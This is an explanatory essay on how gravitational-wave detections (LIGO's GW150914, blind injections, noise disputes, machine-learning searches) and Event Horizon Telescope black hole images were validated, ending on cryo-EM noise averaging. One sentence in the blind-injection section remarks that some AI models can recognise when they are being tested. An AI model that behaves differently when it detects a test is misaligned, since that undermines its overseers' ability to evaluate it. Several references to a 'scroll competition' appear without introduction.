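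When two black holes spiral together, general relativity predicts a wave that rises in pitch and strength until they merge. Matched filtering searches the data for this shape by sliding a predicted wave, called a template, along the recording, multiplying the two point by point, and adding up the products. Suppose the template is (1, −1, 1). If a stretch of the recording is (3, −2, 4), the sum is 3 + 2 + 4 = 9. If it is (3, 2, −4), the sum is 3 − 2 − 4 = −3. A recording that rises and falls with the template gives a large total, while in random noise the positive and negative products tend to cancel.

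The full calculation also gives less weight to frequencies at which the detector is noisy. Abbott, Abbott and colleagues (2016), in *GW150914*, define the signal-to-noise ratio ρ at time t as:

ρ(t) = |⟨s|h⟩(t)| / √⟨h|h⟩

⟨s|h⟩(t) = 4 ∫ [s̃(f) h̃*(f) / Sₙ(f)] e^(2πift) df

Here s̃ and h̃ are the recording and the template broken down by frequency f, and the asterisk marks a complex conjugate. The integral runs over all positive frequencies. Sₙ is the strength of the noise at each frequency, and the exponential term shifts the template to time t. Dividing by √⟨h|h⟩ keeps the template's size from affecting ρ. In steady noise, ρ is typically about 1.4 in one detector. For the 2015 signal, named GW150914 after its date, ρ reached 24 when the researchers combined both detectors.

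Nobody knows in advance how heavy the black holes will be, so the 2015 search used about 250,000 templates. Detectors also produce glitches, brief bursts of noise that can match a template fairly well. To catch these, the software splits the template into frequency bands and checks that each contributes its expected share. It expresses the mismatch as a number, χ², which should be near 1 for a real wave, and lowers the score of anything above that:

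adjusted ρ = ρ / [(1 + (χ²)³) / 2]^(1/6)

The score of a glitch with a ρ of 10 and a χ² of 4 would drop to about 5.6. The search then keeps only events that match the same template at both sites within 15 milliseconds of each other, which allows 10 milliseconds for travel between the sites and 5 for timing errors.

A search that uses templates looks only for waves that theorists have already predicted, so the templates act as a prior. LIGO therefore also runs a generic search for any burst of energy that looks similar in both detectors. This search flagged GW150914 first, within three minutes.

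### Sliding one recording against the other

Even with these precautions, noise at the two sites will sometimes match by chance. The simplest null test, shielding a detector from gravitational waves and counting its false alarms, is impossible because nothing can block the waves. Instead, analysts add 0.1 seconds to every time in one detector's list of events. A real wave's two arrivals then appear about a tenth of a second apart and no longer line up, so any events that do line up are chance coincidences. Shifting by 0.2 seconds produces a new set of coincidences, and so on.

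This yields an enormous amount of artificial data from a short run. The main search had about 16 days of data in which both detectors were working:

- 16 days is 1,382,400 seconds, which allows about 13.8 million shifts of 0.1 seconds.
- Each shift yields about 16 days of chance coincidences, so 13.8 million shifts yield roughly 606,000 years.

Abbott and colleagues used shifted data to produce the equivalent of 608,000 years of background noise. No chance coincidence in the relevant class scored as high as GW150914, so they could conclude only that noise produces such an event less than once in that time. They had sorted the templates into three classes, and noise could cause a false alarm in any of them, so they divided the 608,000 years by three. This put the false alarm rate below one in 203,000 years.

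To find the probability of a false alarm during the run itself, they used this formula:

F = 1 − exp[−T(1 + n) / T_b]

T is the 16 days of observation, T_b is the 608,000 years of background, and n is the number of background events that scored higher, which is zero here. F comes to about 7 × 10⁻⁸, or 2 × 10⁻⁷ after multiplying by three. Physicists call this a significance of 5.1 sigma, because it is about as unlikely as a normally distributed value landing 5.1 standard deviations above average. This figure is the probability that noise alone would produce such a strong event in 16 days, not the probability that this event was noise.

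Longer runs give much stronger limits. *Binary Black Hole Mergers in the first Advanced LIGO Observing Run* (2016) used about three times as much data. This also allowed three times as many shifts, so the background grew about ninefold. The limit tightened to one false alarm in about 1.7 million years, or 5.3 sigma.

Instead of shifting the data, a second program, GstLAL, measures how often each detector produces each kind of noise event, then calculates how often these events should coincide. *Weak in the Presence of Beauty* (2026), a review of the field, gives GstLAL's false alarm probability for GW150914 as 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹. That is thousands of times smaller than the limit from the shifted data, but it depends more heavily on a model of the noise, and LIGO quoted the more cautious limit.

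The analysts also had to avoid adjusting the search to suit the event. They had chosen its settings using earlier data, and they froze all tuning once the generic search had found the signal. The team did not claim the second-strongest event in the run as a detection. Noise would produce one like it every 2.3 years, which gives a 2% chance of seeing at least one in 16 days.

Time shifting can miss two kinds of noise. All 608,000 years of shifted data come from the same 16 days, so a kind of glitch that occurs only once a year may be missing. The method also assumes that noise at one site is independent of noise at the other. A magnetic disturbance that reached both sites together would, like a gravitational wave, line up in the real data but not in the shifted data.

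LIGO looks for such disturbances with seismometers, microphones, magnetometers and other sensors at each site. *Observation of Gravitational Waves from a Binary Black Hole Merger* (Abbott, 2016), which announced the discovery, reports that staff had measured the equipment's response by shaking it and exposing it to sound, magnetic fields and radio waves. Nothing the sensors recorded during the second containing GW150914 could account for more than 6% of the signal's strength.

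### The planted signal of 2010

LIGO plants signals to test whether a search would detect a real wave. *Validating gravitational-wave detections* (Biwer, Barker and colleagues, 2016) describes how staff move a detector's mirrors to imitate a passing wave, which tests the instrument as well as the software. Usually everyone knows when a signal is being planted. In a blind injection, a small team plants one in secret to see how the scientists will judge it.

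In *Certainty is a contact sport*, the journalist Nicola Twilley reports that everyone knew which four people were in the blind-injection group. But Gabriela González, LIGO's spokeswoman, told her, "we didn't know what, when, or whether." The group could plant several signals during a run or none, and it sealed the details in an envelope.

On 16 September 2010, the detectors recorded a strong signal with the rising pitch of a merger. According to LIGO's account, *"Blind injection" stress-tests LIGO and Virgo's search for gravitational waves*, the scientists on duty noticed the signal within a minute or so. They called it the Big Dog because it seemed to come from the direction of Canis Major, and they asked partner observatories to look there for a flash of light or X-rays. The observatories found nothing they could connect with it. Virgo, a detector in Italy, had also recorded the signal,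 though more weakly.

Over the next six months, the teams estimated that noise would produce such a coincidence about once in 7,000 years. They looked for causes other than a gravitational wave that could have affected distant sites together, and the only plausible one was a blind injection. They wrote a paper announcing evidence for the merger of two black holes, and a separate committee reviewed the work. Everyone then voted that the evidence was strong enough to announce a discovery.

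On 14 March 2011, about 300 members gathered in Arcadia, California, and another 100 watched by video, to see the envelope opened. Its contents showed that the Big Dog was a planted signal. The analysts had recovered the signal's shape well, but the listed source was a black hole merging with a neutron star, not with another black hole, and its position was far from Canis Major.

Within hours the analysts traced both discrepancies to the software that had created the fake signal. It used an outdated model of the wave, which made the neutron star look like a black hole. It had also reversed the sign of the signal in one detector, which made the source appear elsewhere in the sky. Once the analysts allowed for these errors, they recovered the right answers.

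The exercise showed that the search could find a signal of this kind and that the scientists could take it from detection to a paper. It also showed that a fault in one detector can produce a wrong position that looks reasonable. Hundreds of people had examined the event for months without finding the reversed sign. One planted signal cannot show how often a search misses waves, so analysts add large numbers of simulated signals to the data and count how many they recover.

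Blind injections also affected how people thought about every other event. Slides by LIGO (2017) describe the temptation to promote an event because it might win a Nobel Prize, or to dismiss it as a probable fake and get some sleep. Knowing that any event could be fake gave enthusiasts a reason to doubt it and skeptics a reason to take it seriously. But the secrecy depended on members following the rules, because injections left traces in the recorded data that any member could have looked for. Some AI models can now similarly recognise when they are being tested.

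### Could someone have faked the 2015 signal?

When GW150914 arrived, many LIGO scientists assumed it was another planted test signal. It was strong and very clean, and it came while engineers were still preparing the upgraded detectors for their first official run. Riles, a LIGO physicist at the University of Michigan, remembers a colleague announcing on a conference call that the blind-injection team had planted nothing, and another colleague very slowly asking for confirmation.

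That ruled out an authorised test, but not an accident or a hoax. Matthew Evans investigated those possibilities in *Following GW150914 Through the DARM Signal Chain*. Light sensors in the detector measure the difference between the arms, and a control system uses their readings to push the mirrors back into place. The system records the signal at more than 30 points along the way. Evans used the sensor readings to calculate what every later recording should contain, then compared his calculations with the actual recordings. If someone had added a signal partway along, the recordings after that point would not have matched. They all matched, except for a few that were too coarse or too contaminated by other signals for an exact comparison.

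Evans also checked that his method could detect a fake signal. He applied it to a time when staff had injected an imitation of GW150914 into the control system, and the mismatch was obvious. A second imitation, made by pushing a mirror with a separate laser, did not show up in this comparison because it acted on the mirror as a real wave would. That laser's monitor did record it, and the same monitor showed nothing unusual at the time of GW150914.

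A hoaxer might also have tampered with the electronics directly. Evans's slides from October 2015, *How we know GW150914 was NOT an injection* (Evans, 2015), describe the easiest method he could think of, which was to hide a programmed iPod inside the equipment at each site. The monitors would miss this, but the culprit would have needed detailed knowledge of both detectors, hours alone with the equipment, and a way to remove the devices afterwards. Staff inspected and photographed the electronics and found nothing suspicious. Evans concluded that a fake was not impossible but would have required a conspiracy among LIGO's most knowledgeable people. The scroll competition's organisers had a similar worry about hidden pictures, but they could inspect only code and training data, while LIGO had recordings from dozens of points in the instrument.

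### The dispute over correlated noise

In *On the time lags of the LIGO signals* (2017), Creswell, von Hausegger and colleagues at the Niels Bohr Institute in Copenhagen used the data LIGO had released around GW150914 to challenge the assumption behind time shifting. They agreed that the signal stood out clearly, with or without templates. But they reported that the noise in the two detectors was correlated, most strongly at a delay of about 7 milliseconds, the same as the delay between the signal's arrivals. If the detectors shared noise with that delay, the shifted data would underestimate how often noise could imitate a wave.

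The first of their two main pieces of evidence came from steady tones near 35 hertz, which LIGO adds to calibrate the detectors. During the 0.2 seconds around the event, the tones at the two sites matched best with a delay of about 7 milliseconds. This is weak evidence, because a 35-hertz tone repeats every 29 milliseconds. Two such tones therefore line up, either peak to peak or peak to trough, about every 14 milliseconds, and random timing would produce a match within half a millisecond of the signal's delay roughly 7% of the time. The group also had to widen LIGO's usual frequency range to keep one of the tones in the data.

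The second piece of evidence was more serious. The group subtracted the predicted wave from each recording and found that the remainders, called residuals, also matched best at the signal's delay. Andrew Jackson, who led the group, told Quanta Magazine (2017) that the consequences might range from a slight change in the wave's shape to "a total rejection" of the discovery.

The residuals came from a figure in the discovery paper. The wave in that figure was a simulation whose timing and strength LIGO's researchers had adjusted by eye to fit the data, for illustration. Subtracting a wave fitted this way leaves some of the signal behind. If the signal has height 10 in both recordings and the simulation has height 9, a wave of height 1 remains in each, with the same delay as the original. The match that Creswell and colleagues found could therefore come from the signal itself.

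Nielsen, Nitz and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating the noise residuals around the gravitational wave event GW150914*, tested this by subtracting the best-fitting wave instead. The strength of the correlation near the signal's delay fell from 0.80 to 0.37, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. They made the same measurement on about 100,000 samples of simulated noise and about 10,000 samples of real data from before and after the event. Noise produced a correlation as strong as 0.80 about once in 1,000 tries, and one as strong as 0.37 about 40% of the time.

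This answers the objection about the residuals well, because a single change to the subtraction made the suspicious match disappear. The test covered only a few minutes around one event, so it does not prove that the detectors never share noise. All four researchers had co-authored LIGO's 2016 search paper, so they weren't complete outsiders, but they worked from public data and released their residuals for others to check.

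Green and Moffat (2017), in *Extraction of black hole coalescence waveforms from noisy data*, provided a more independent check by extracting the signals from the public data with their own method. Their results agreed with LIGO's templates. For GW150914, they also extracted the signal without a template, assuming only that its frequency changed smoothly, as it should in a merger.

LIGO (2018) blamed the criticism on "misunderstandings of public data products", but the caption of the original figure did not mention that anyone had matched the wave by eye, so outsiders had little reason to suspect it. *A guide to LIGO-Virgo detector noise and extraction of transient gravitational-wave signals* (2019) acknowledged that the residuals in the figure were correlated at about 3 sigma and that the subtraction had been imperfect. With a better subtraction, it too found no significant correlation.

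### A merger that telescopes also saw

The strongest support for the method came from a merger of two neutron stars, the dense remnants of exploded stars, which LIGO and Virgo detected on 17 August 2017. Unlike black holes, neutron stars can give off light when they collide. About 1.7 seconds after the gravitational waves ended, NASA's Fermi satellite detected a burst of gamma rays. Some 11 hours later, astronomers found a new point of light in a galaxy about 130 million light years away, within the area of sky LIGO and Virgo had indicated.

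This was a physical check, because telescopes and gamma-ray detectors have almost nothing in common with LIGO's mirrors. Noise shared by Hanford and Livingston could not have made a distant galaxy brighten. The observation showed that the same detectors and much the same analysis could find a real event and locate it correctly. It could not confirm GW150914 itself, because merging black holes are not expected to emit light, so astronomers still depend on shifted data, planted signals and agreement between detectors for those events.

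### Searches that use machine learning

A neural network can search for gravitational waves without comparing the data with every template. It is trained on noise with and without simulated waves, and then scores new data. *Applications of machine learning in gravitational wave research with current interferometric detectors* (2024) reports that trained networks running on 16 processor cores can process data about 1,000 times faster than the detectors record it.

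Researchers can find a network's false alarm rate by running it on shifted data and counting how often it gives noise a score at least as high as the candidate signal's. The score alone doesn't give this rate, because a score of 0.99 might mean that 99% of similar training examples contained a wave, and waves are far rarer in real data than in most training sets. Researchers don't need to know how the network works to do this, so time shifting is as fair a test of a neural network as of a template search.

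Measuring the background with time shifts can take much more computing for a neural network than for a template search. The template search shifts only a short list of events it has already found at each site, while a network that examines both detectors' data together has to process the data again after every shift. On one computer running at 1,000 times real time, a year of background would take about nine hours, and the 608,000 years used for GW150914 would take about six centuries.

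Researchers have compared networks with older searches in contests where the organisers hide simulated waves in noise. *MLGWSC-1* (Schäfer and Zelenka, 2022) describes one with four datasets. The easiest contained simple signals in artificial noise, while the hardest used real LIGO noise and a wider range of black holes. The organisers set every search to allow one false alarm a month and measured how far away it could detect a merger.

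In artificial noise, the best networks reached 95% of the distance that standard template searches achieved, but in real noise the best reached only 70%. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so a search with 70% of the range covers only about 34% of the volume and would miss about two-thirds of the mergers that the standard search could find. Performance in artificial noise did not predict performance on real data well, just as networks trained on scroll fragments had at first failed on the sealed scroll.

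Some networks beat the standard searches on some of the data, but only when the organisers allowed more than 200 false alarms a month. Even one false alarm a month is far too many for a discovery like the one in 2015. The contest shows which methods are promising, but it cannot show how they perform at the much lower false-alarm rates needed to be confident about a single event.

Machine learning already has a smaller role in LIGO's official catalogues. *GWTC-5.0* (2026), by the LIGO, Virgo and KAGRA collaborations, describes the methods behind the latest one, which adds data up to January 2025. Four of the five programs that supplied candidates use templates. The fifth, cWB-BBH, looks for bursts of energy that are similar at Hanford and Livingston. It summarises each burst in up to 25 numbers, such as its frequency and how well the two detectors agree. XGBoost, a machine learning program,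 then turns these numbers into a weight between 0, for a glitch, and 1, for a wave. The collaborations added this step after their third catalogue, for those of 2025 and 2026.

The search multiplies its ordinary score by this weight, then compares the result with about 1,000 years of shifted data. This limits the harm a poor classifier can do. If the classifier often mistakes glitches for waves, it will also give high scores to glitches in the shifted data, and the estimated false alarm rate will rise. The main danger is overfitting, because XGBoost trains partly on noise from the shifted data. If analysts used those same examples to measure false alarms, the noise would look easier to reject than it is.

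XGBoost's performance also depends on its training signals, which are simulated mergers. The collaborations report that it still works for unusual mergers, such as those of black holes on elongated orbits, but a planted-signal test can confirm this only for types that someone has simulated. The template searches have a similar gap, since their templates are built for nearly circular orbits.

For each candidate, the catalogue also estimates the probability that it is real:

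p = (expected signals at that score) / (expected signals + expected noise events at that score)

If astronomers expect nine real waves for every noise event at a certain score, the probability p that a candidate with that score is real is 0.9. This estimate depends on how common they think such mergers are, which they infer mostly from earlier detections. The assumed rate hardly affects p for a strong event like GW150914, but a weak candidate gets a higher p if it resembles mergers already in the catalogue than if it does not, much as a faint word in a scroll is easier to accept when it belongs to a familiar phrase.

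The 2024 review describes two neural networks, developed by separate groups, that went further and found signals in public data on their own. Most of these signals were already in the catalogues, which is a useful check because other searches had found them independently. One of the groups, led by Alexandra Koloniari, also reported candidates that were not in the catalogues. These are harder to judge, because the network may be better at finding certain weak waves, or the candidates may be the false alarms that any search produces if it accepts weaker events.

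None of the five programs that supplied candidates for the 2026 catalogue is a stand-alone neural network, so a candidate reported only by such a network does not have the same standing as one in the catalogue. Within the catalogue, each program's false alarm rate applies only to that program. If the five programs each produce one false alarm a year, and the false alarms are all different, someone who accepts candidates from any of them will accept five false alarms a year.

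Researchers have begun to use machine learning to combine the searches. *Combining gravitational wave search pipelines to find subthreshold signals in GWTC-5.0* (2026) uses it to look for waves too weak for any one program to report with confidence. The method was trained on the programs' results from an earlier run on data containing simulated signals. Such training can show which patterns of agreement are typical of real waves, which is an advantage over counting how many programs found an event. Most of the programs look for similar templates in the same recordings, so a single glitch may trigger false detections in several of them.

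## Imaging a black hole with four teams working apart

The black hole at the centre of the galaxy M87 is always there to observe, unlike the merger LIGO detected in 2015, which was over in a fraction of a second. But it is hard to image because it looks so small from Earth. In April 2019 the Event Horizon Telescope (EHT), a collaboration that combines radio telescopes on several continents, published an image of it that shows a bright ring with a dark centre. The ring is about 42 microarcseconds across, roughly a hundred-millionth of a degree.

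General relativity predicts such a ring, because a black hole bends the radio waves from the hot gas around it and captures those that come too close. No other instrument could take a comparable picture, so the collaboration had to find out whether its methods would have produced a ring even if the source had none.

### Why many images fit the data

Any image is a sum of striped patterns of different widths, directions and strengths. When two telescopes record the same source, a computer can combine the recordings to find the strength and position of one such pattern. The angle between its stripes is the wavelength divided by the distance between the telescopes as seen from the source. The EHT observed at a wavelength of 1.3 millimetres, and the two telescopes farthest apart measured stripes about 25 microarcseconds apart.

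To calculate the image directly, astronomers would need to measure stripes of every width and direction. In April 2017 the EHT observed M87 on four nights with seven telescopes. Two were close together in Chile and two in Hawaii, so the array had only five separate sites, which made ten widely spaced pairs of sites. Each pair measured a range of stripes as the Earth turned, but large gaps remained. Images that differ only in the stripes that fall in these gaps fit the data equally well, just as (5, 5) and (9, 1) both fit a total of 10.

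The gaps matter more the larger the source might be. *First M87 Event Horizon Telescope Results. IV* (2019), the collaboration's paper on imaging, estimates the maximum number of independent details in an image by dividing the width of the field by the finest stripe spacing and squaring the result. This gives about 26 details for a field 128 microarcseconds wide and about 2,600 for a field ten times as wide, and the data could not determine nearly that many. The collaboration therefore relied heavily on the assumption that the source was compact, and critics later attacked that assumption.

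The atmosphere causes another problem by delaying the waves differently above each telescope. Suppose the delays shift the phases, which give the positions of the stripes, by a, b and c at telescopes A, B and C. The three pairs then measure:

- A and B: true phase + a − b
- B and C: true phase + b − c
- C and A: true phase + c − a

The errors cancel in the sum, which astronomers call the closure phase. A similar combination of signal strengths from four telescopes cancels errors in their sensitivity. At any moment, five sites provide ten strengths and ten phases. Astronomers can combine these into 11 independent closure quantities that do not depend on calibrating the telescopes.

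### Two ways to fill the gaps

The older family of methods, CLEAN, begins with a "dirty image" calculated as if all the unmeasured stripes had zero strength. In this image, even a single point of light has false bright patches around it, in a pattern called the dirty beam. CLEAN finds the brightest spot, treats it as a point of light, and subtracts a fraction of the dirty beam centred there. It repeats this many times, then redraws all the points as small, blurred spots. The user can restrict the search to a window where they expect light.

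Between rounds, astronomers often use the current image to correct the telescopes' errors, a step called self-calibration. If that image is wrong, the corrections can make the data fit the wrong image better, much as pseudo-labels can reinforce a mistaken guess about ink.

The second family treats imaging as an optimisation problem. A program searches for the image I with the lowest value of

J(I) = Σ αχ²(I) − Σ βS(I)

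Each χ² measures how badly the image fits one kind of data, and each S scores a property the user prefers, such as smoothness or a mostly empty sky. The weights α and β set the balance between fitting the data and satisfying those preferences. The prior is therefore explicit, but someone still has to choose the weights.

### Seven weeks without comparing results

Members of the collaboration already knew what theory predicted, and earlier EHT observations had suggested a source about 40 microarcseconds wide. To keep its imaging experts from also influencing one another, the collaboration divided them into four teams in 2018. The teams could not discuss their images or which telescopes' data looked unreliable. Each team chose its own software and calibration. Two mainly used optimisation and two mainly used CLEAN.

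After seven weeks, the teams submitted their images to a website that compared them. All four showed a ring about 40 microarcseconds across, brighter in the south. The rings differed in thickness and in how their brightness varied around the circle, and one team had assumed more than twice as much total light as the others.

This agreement is good evidence that the ring did not come from one team's choices or from teams copying one another. But all four teams used the same recordings, just as the scroll contestants shared one scan, and all four could have expected a ring. The differences between their images showed that the data constrained the ring's diameter more tightly than its thickness.

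### Testing on shapes without a dark centre

In the second stage, the collaboration replaced the teams' judgement with three automated programs. It simulated what the EHT would have recorded from four known shapes: a ring, a crescent, a filled disk and a pair of round blobs. The simulated data had realistic errors and the same gaps as the real data, and the signal strengths varied with telescope separation much as M87's did. This was a planted-signal test for the ring and crescent. The disk and blobs also provided a null test, because any ring in their reconstructed images would be an artifact of the program.

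The collaboration ran each program with every combination of a range of settings. To pass, a combination had to produce images of M87 that fitted the closure quantities on all four days. Its images of the known shapes also had to be at least as accurate, on average, as the originals blurred to the EHT's resolution.

| Program | Method | Combinations tried | Combinations that passed | Ring diameter on 11 April (microarcseconds) |
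|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIFMAP | CLEAN | 1,008 | 30 | 40.7 ± 2.6 |
| eht-imaging | Optimisation | 37,500 | 1,572 | 41.0 ± 1.4 |
| SMILI | Optimisation | 10,800 | 529 | 42.3 ± 1.6 |

About 4% of the 49,308 combinations passed. DIFMAP's test of fit was easier because the collaboration allowed for an extra 10% error in its data.

Settings chosen because they worked on four shapes might work only on those shapes. The collaboration checked this by repeating the selection, leaving out one shape each time. When it chose settings using only the ring, the crescent and the blobs, all three programs still drew a disk from the disk's data. This is strong evidence that they did not turn every compact source into a ring. But none of the four shapes was much more than 70 microarcseconds wide, so the test was less informative about larger sources. The collaboration argued that bright light farther out would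 have caused variations in the data that a compact image could not fit.

It also removed one site at a time from the real data. Without Hawaii, eht-imaging still produced the ring. Without the telescope in Mexico, the ring remained but its bright side moved to the opposite side, and without Chile or Spain the program could not reconstruct the ring properly. The diameter was more dependable than the details. The collaboration reported a diameter of 42 ± 3 microarcseconds, but could only establish that the ring was no more than about 20 microarcseconds thick. It also warned that the bright knots along the ring might not be real.

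### What changed in 2018

The EHT observed M87 again in April 2018, with a new telescope in Greenland that filled some of the gaps in its coverage. *The persistent shadow of the supermassive black hole of M 87* (Akiyama, Alberdi and colleagues, 2024) reported a ring about 43 microarcseconds across, which *Broadband Multi-wavelength Properties of M87 during the 2018 EHT Campaign* (2024) calls "remarkably consistent" with 2017. If the gaps in 2017 had created the ring, filling some of them should have changed its size or weakened it.

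The ring's bright side, however, moved between 2017 and 2018. Lai, Thyagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Independent interferometric observable confirms black hole shadow in M87*, put its direction at 167 degrees on the best night of 2017 and 205 degrees on the best night of 2018, measured from north through east. That is a shift from slightly east of due south to the south-southwest, which they attribute to turbulence in the gas around the black hole. In the collaboration's tests on a simulated crescent, the optimisation programs were typically about 9 degrees off, so the 38-degree shift is probably real. Such a shift would also be expected if gravity sets the ring's size while moving gas determines which side is brightest.

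Dahale (2025) found with five imaging methods that the 2018 ring was slightly oval.

### A core and a knot instead of a ring

Miyoshi, Kato and Makino (2022), in *The jet and resolved features of the central supermassive black hole*, used CLEAN to reconstruct an image from the public 2017 data and got a different result, with no ring. Their image shows a bright core, a knot about 33 microarcseconds away, and faint light along the much larger jet of material that M87 is known to eject.

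Miyoshi and his co-authors blame the collaboration's ring on gaps in the data. The 2017 observations include no stripes with spacings between 44 and 46 microarcseconds, and few near 42. The dirty beam has false patches about 45 microarcseconds from its centre that are more than 70% as bright as the centre. Someone who mistook these for real light, and searched only inside a small window, might assemble a ring of about the right size. When they ran the collaboration's DIFMAP program without its window, the ring disappeared and a core and knot appeared.

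Their concern about the window is reasonable. The collaboration warns in its imaging paper that restricting the field wrongly can create false structure, and it tried no DIFMAP window wider than 100 microarcseconds. The eht-imaging program also began its search from a round blob, and only settings with a blob 40 or 50 microarcseconds wide passed. Starting from such a blob could have favoured a source of about the ring's size. It is less likely to explain the dark centre, because the blob was brightest in the middle.

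Another of their experiments is less convincing. They simulated noise-free data from a single point of light, self-calibrated the data using the collaboration's ring as the assumed image, and searched inside a small window. This produced a ring, and assuming two points instead produced two points. The experiment demonstrates the danger of self-calibration well, but it doesn't show what happened with M87, because the first calibration in DIFMAP assumed a single point. Comparing closure phases should also have exposed the mistake, since a point source has closure phases of zero however poorly the telescopes are calibrated, and the lopsided ring would produce other values. The collaboration had also made an image of M87 from closure quantities alone, without self-calibration, and the ring was still there.

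Miyoshi and colleagues argue that their image fits the signal strengths better than the collaboration's rings do. But they had first calibrated the data to each image, and they acknowledge that this makes the comparison only a test of internal consistency. Closure phases allow a fairer comparison, and the two images fit those about equally well. In data averaged over three minutes from the first two days, the errors had a spread of 40.5 degrees for their image and 38.5 degrees for the ring. For the last two days, the spreads were 43.2 and 43.7 degrees. The ring in this comparison came from DIFMAP, whose images fitted the closure phases less well than those of the two optimisation programs.

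Their image also contains more than 1,000 points of light, which gives it a lot of freedom to fit errors in the data. They concede that one bright spot at its edge is not real. A follow-up with the same main title, *The jet and resolved features of the central supermassive black hole* (2024), acknowledges that no independent observation had shown the core and knot, so the only evidence for them had been how well they fitted the data.

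The collaboration replied that the critics had misunderstood its data and methods, and that the ring appears across a wide range of fields of view. It also said that the data cannot determine the shape of the large jet. The programs had missed a faint jet that was present in the collaboration's own simulations, so the absence of a jet from the 2019 image is not evidence that the image is wrong.

### The dispute over the Milky Way's black hole

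The black hole at the centre of the Milky Way is harder to image than M87's because its surroundings change during a single night. The collaboration used five separate teams this time. According to *First Sagittarius A Event Horizon Telescope Results. III* (2023), the organisers let each team submit three images because the teams were not comfortable submitting only one. Most of the collaboration's later reconstructions showed a ring about 50 microarcseconds across, but the bright patches fell in three different arrangements, and a small group of images had no ring. The evidence for a ring is therefore weaker than it is for M87.

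Miyoshi, Kato and Makino (2024), in *An Independent Hybrid Imaging of Sgr A*, again attributed the ring to the dirty beam. Their own image is elongated east to west and brighter in the east. NAOJ (2024), the Japanese observatory where Miyoshi works, reports that the team interprets the bright side as gas moving towards us. The collaboration rejected the analysis. According to heise's *Allegedly faulty image of Sagittarius A*, the collaboration objected that Miyoshi's team had ignored changes in the source and worked too much towards an assumed shape.

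In an abstract for a spring 2026 meeting, the critics Miyoshi, Kato and colleagues still maintain that the dirty beam strongly affects the EHT's images of both black holes. They also describe comparing about a billion candidate images of the Milky Way's black hole by how well each matched the closure phases. The best match supports their elongated disk, but it also contains what they believe is the black hole's shadow. The two sides may therefore agree that there is a dark region but disagree about the shape of the light around it.

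Picking the best of a billion images is risky because some will match the noise by chance. The team could test for this by using half of the closure phases to choose an image and the other half to score it. Even this test is difficult if the source changes during the night, because no single still image should fit all of the night's data.

### Training on black holes and on photographs

PRIMO, a machine learning method, takes its prior from physics. *Principal-Component Interferometric Modeling (PRIMO), an Algorithm for EHT Data I* (2022) describes how its developers simulated gas around black holes, made images from the simulations, and extracted a set of patterns that capture how those images vary. PRIMO builds each new image by adding the patterns together:

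image = a₁C₁ + a₂C₂ + … + aₙCₙ

The program keeps the patterns C fixed and adjusts only the amounts a until the sum fits the telescope data. *The Image of the M87 Black Hole Reconstructed with PRIMO* (2023) applies this method to the 2017 observations and presents a sharper ring than the one published in 2019.

PRIMO's ring is weak evidence that M87 has a ring, because PRIMO learned from simulated images that contain one. The developers justify relying on these simulations partly on the grounds that methods without them had already found a ring. PRIMO is more useful for estimating how thick the ring is, assuming the source is a black hole of the kind simulated. Even then, some of the sharpness comes from the simulations, because the telescopes did not measure the finest details. Lockhart and Gralla had already warned, in *How narrow is the M87 ring?* (2021), that some of the collaboration's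 models suggested rings too narrow to fit easily with theory.

The developers tested PRIMO on simulated black holes quite different from those it had learned from, and found no significant bias in the ring's diameter. This is a good check on black holes with unusual properties, but it is not a null test. A null test would give PRIMO data from a disk, or from Miyoshi's core and knot, to see whether it fails to fit them or fits them with a false ring. *Parameter Inference of Black Hole Images using Deep Learning in Visibility Space* (2025) uses neural networks to estimate a black hole's properties directly from the measurements, without making an image. Like PRIMO, these networks learn from simulations, so both methods assume what kind of source they are measuring.

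Lai and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, avoided this problem by training a network mainly on everyday photographs. They wanted to keep astronomical expectations out of the prior (*Towards independent event horizon imaging of the supermassive black holes in M87*, 2026). The network receives only closure quantities and generates many possible images. The team first tried it on two other EHT targets, the galaxies 3C 279 and Centaurus A, in *Conditional Image Diffusion with Interferometric Closure Invariants* (2026). The results closely resembled the collaboration's images, though that measures agreement rather than accuracy.

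For M87, Lai and colleagues tested each network on simulated data and did not change it after running it on the real data. They found a ring 42.2 ± 1.5 microarcseconds across, using data from eight nights in 2017, 2018 and 2021. The uncertainty is the spread between nights, so it leaves out any error that affected every night equally. The training set had also included simple shapes, some of them rings, so the team retrained the network without them and found that the image did not change significantly.

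They also addressed Miyoshi's main objection by using fields 128, 225 and 450 microarcseconds wide. On the best night of each year, the ring stayed about the same size in all three. It was sometimes less clear on nights with poorer data, including 5 April 2017, the night whose data Miyoshi's team had used to demonstrate the effect of the field's width. This is the best answer so far to the claim that a narrow field created the ring. But the widest field is still much smaller than the region in which Miyoshi's team reports light from the jet, and the new analysis uses the collaboration's recordings. Lai and colleagues cite only two analyses without a clear ring, both by Miyoshi's team.

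The black hole's mass provides a separate check, because it determines how large the ring should be. The measured diameter implies a mass about 6.5 billion times the Sun's. Astronomers had earlier estimated 6.6 billion from the motions of nearby stars, but only 3.5 billion from the motion of gas, a mass that would make the ring about 23 microarcseconds across. The stellar estimate supports the image, but the conflicting gas estimate weakens that support. Lai and colleagues expect new James Webb Space Telescope data on motions near M87's centre to narrow the range of mass estimates.

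## Pictures and words produced from noise

The EHT's imaging programs passed a null test when they were given data from a disk and produced a disk rather than a ring. Methods in two other fields have done worse. In electron microscopy, averaging pure noise can produce a picture of whatever the researcher was looking for. This danger was central to a dispute over the structure of an HIV protein. In brain decoding, programs that turn recordings into text have scored about as well on random numbers as on real recordings.

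### How averaging noise produces Einstein

In cryo-electron microscopy (cryo-EM), researchers freeze many copies of a molecule in a thin layer of ice and photograph them with electrons. Electrons damage the molecules, so researchers must use a low dose, which makes each copy appear as a faint smudge. They must average thousands of smudges to see any detail. The copies lie at different positions and angles, so a program first lines up their images, often by comparing each one with a reference picture, or template.

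In 2009 Maxim Shatsky and colleagues generated 1,000 images of pure noise, aligned each one to a photograph of Albert Einstein, and averaged them. The average was a recognisable picture of Einstein, which *Blob-ology and biology of cryo-EM* reprints.

A three-pixel template shows how this happens. Suppose the template is (1, 0, 0), one bright pixel followed by two dark ones, and the program shifts the pixels of each noise image around in a circle until they best match it. The best match always puts the brightest pixel first.

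| | Before alignment | After alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Noise image 1 | (−1, 2, 0) | (2, 0, −1) |
| Noise image 2 | (1, −2, 0) | (1, −2, 0) |
| Noise image 3 | (0, −1, 1) | (1, 0, −1) |
| Average | (0, −0.33, 0.33) | (1.33, −0.67, −0.67) |

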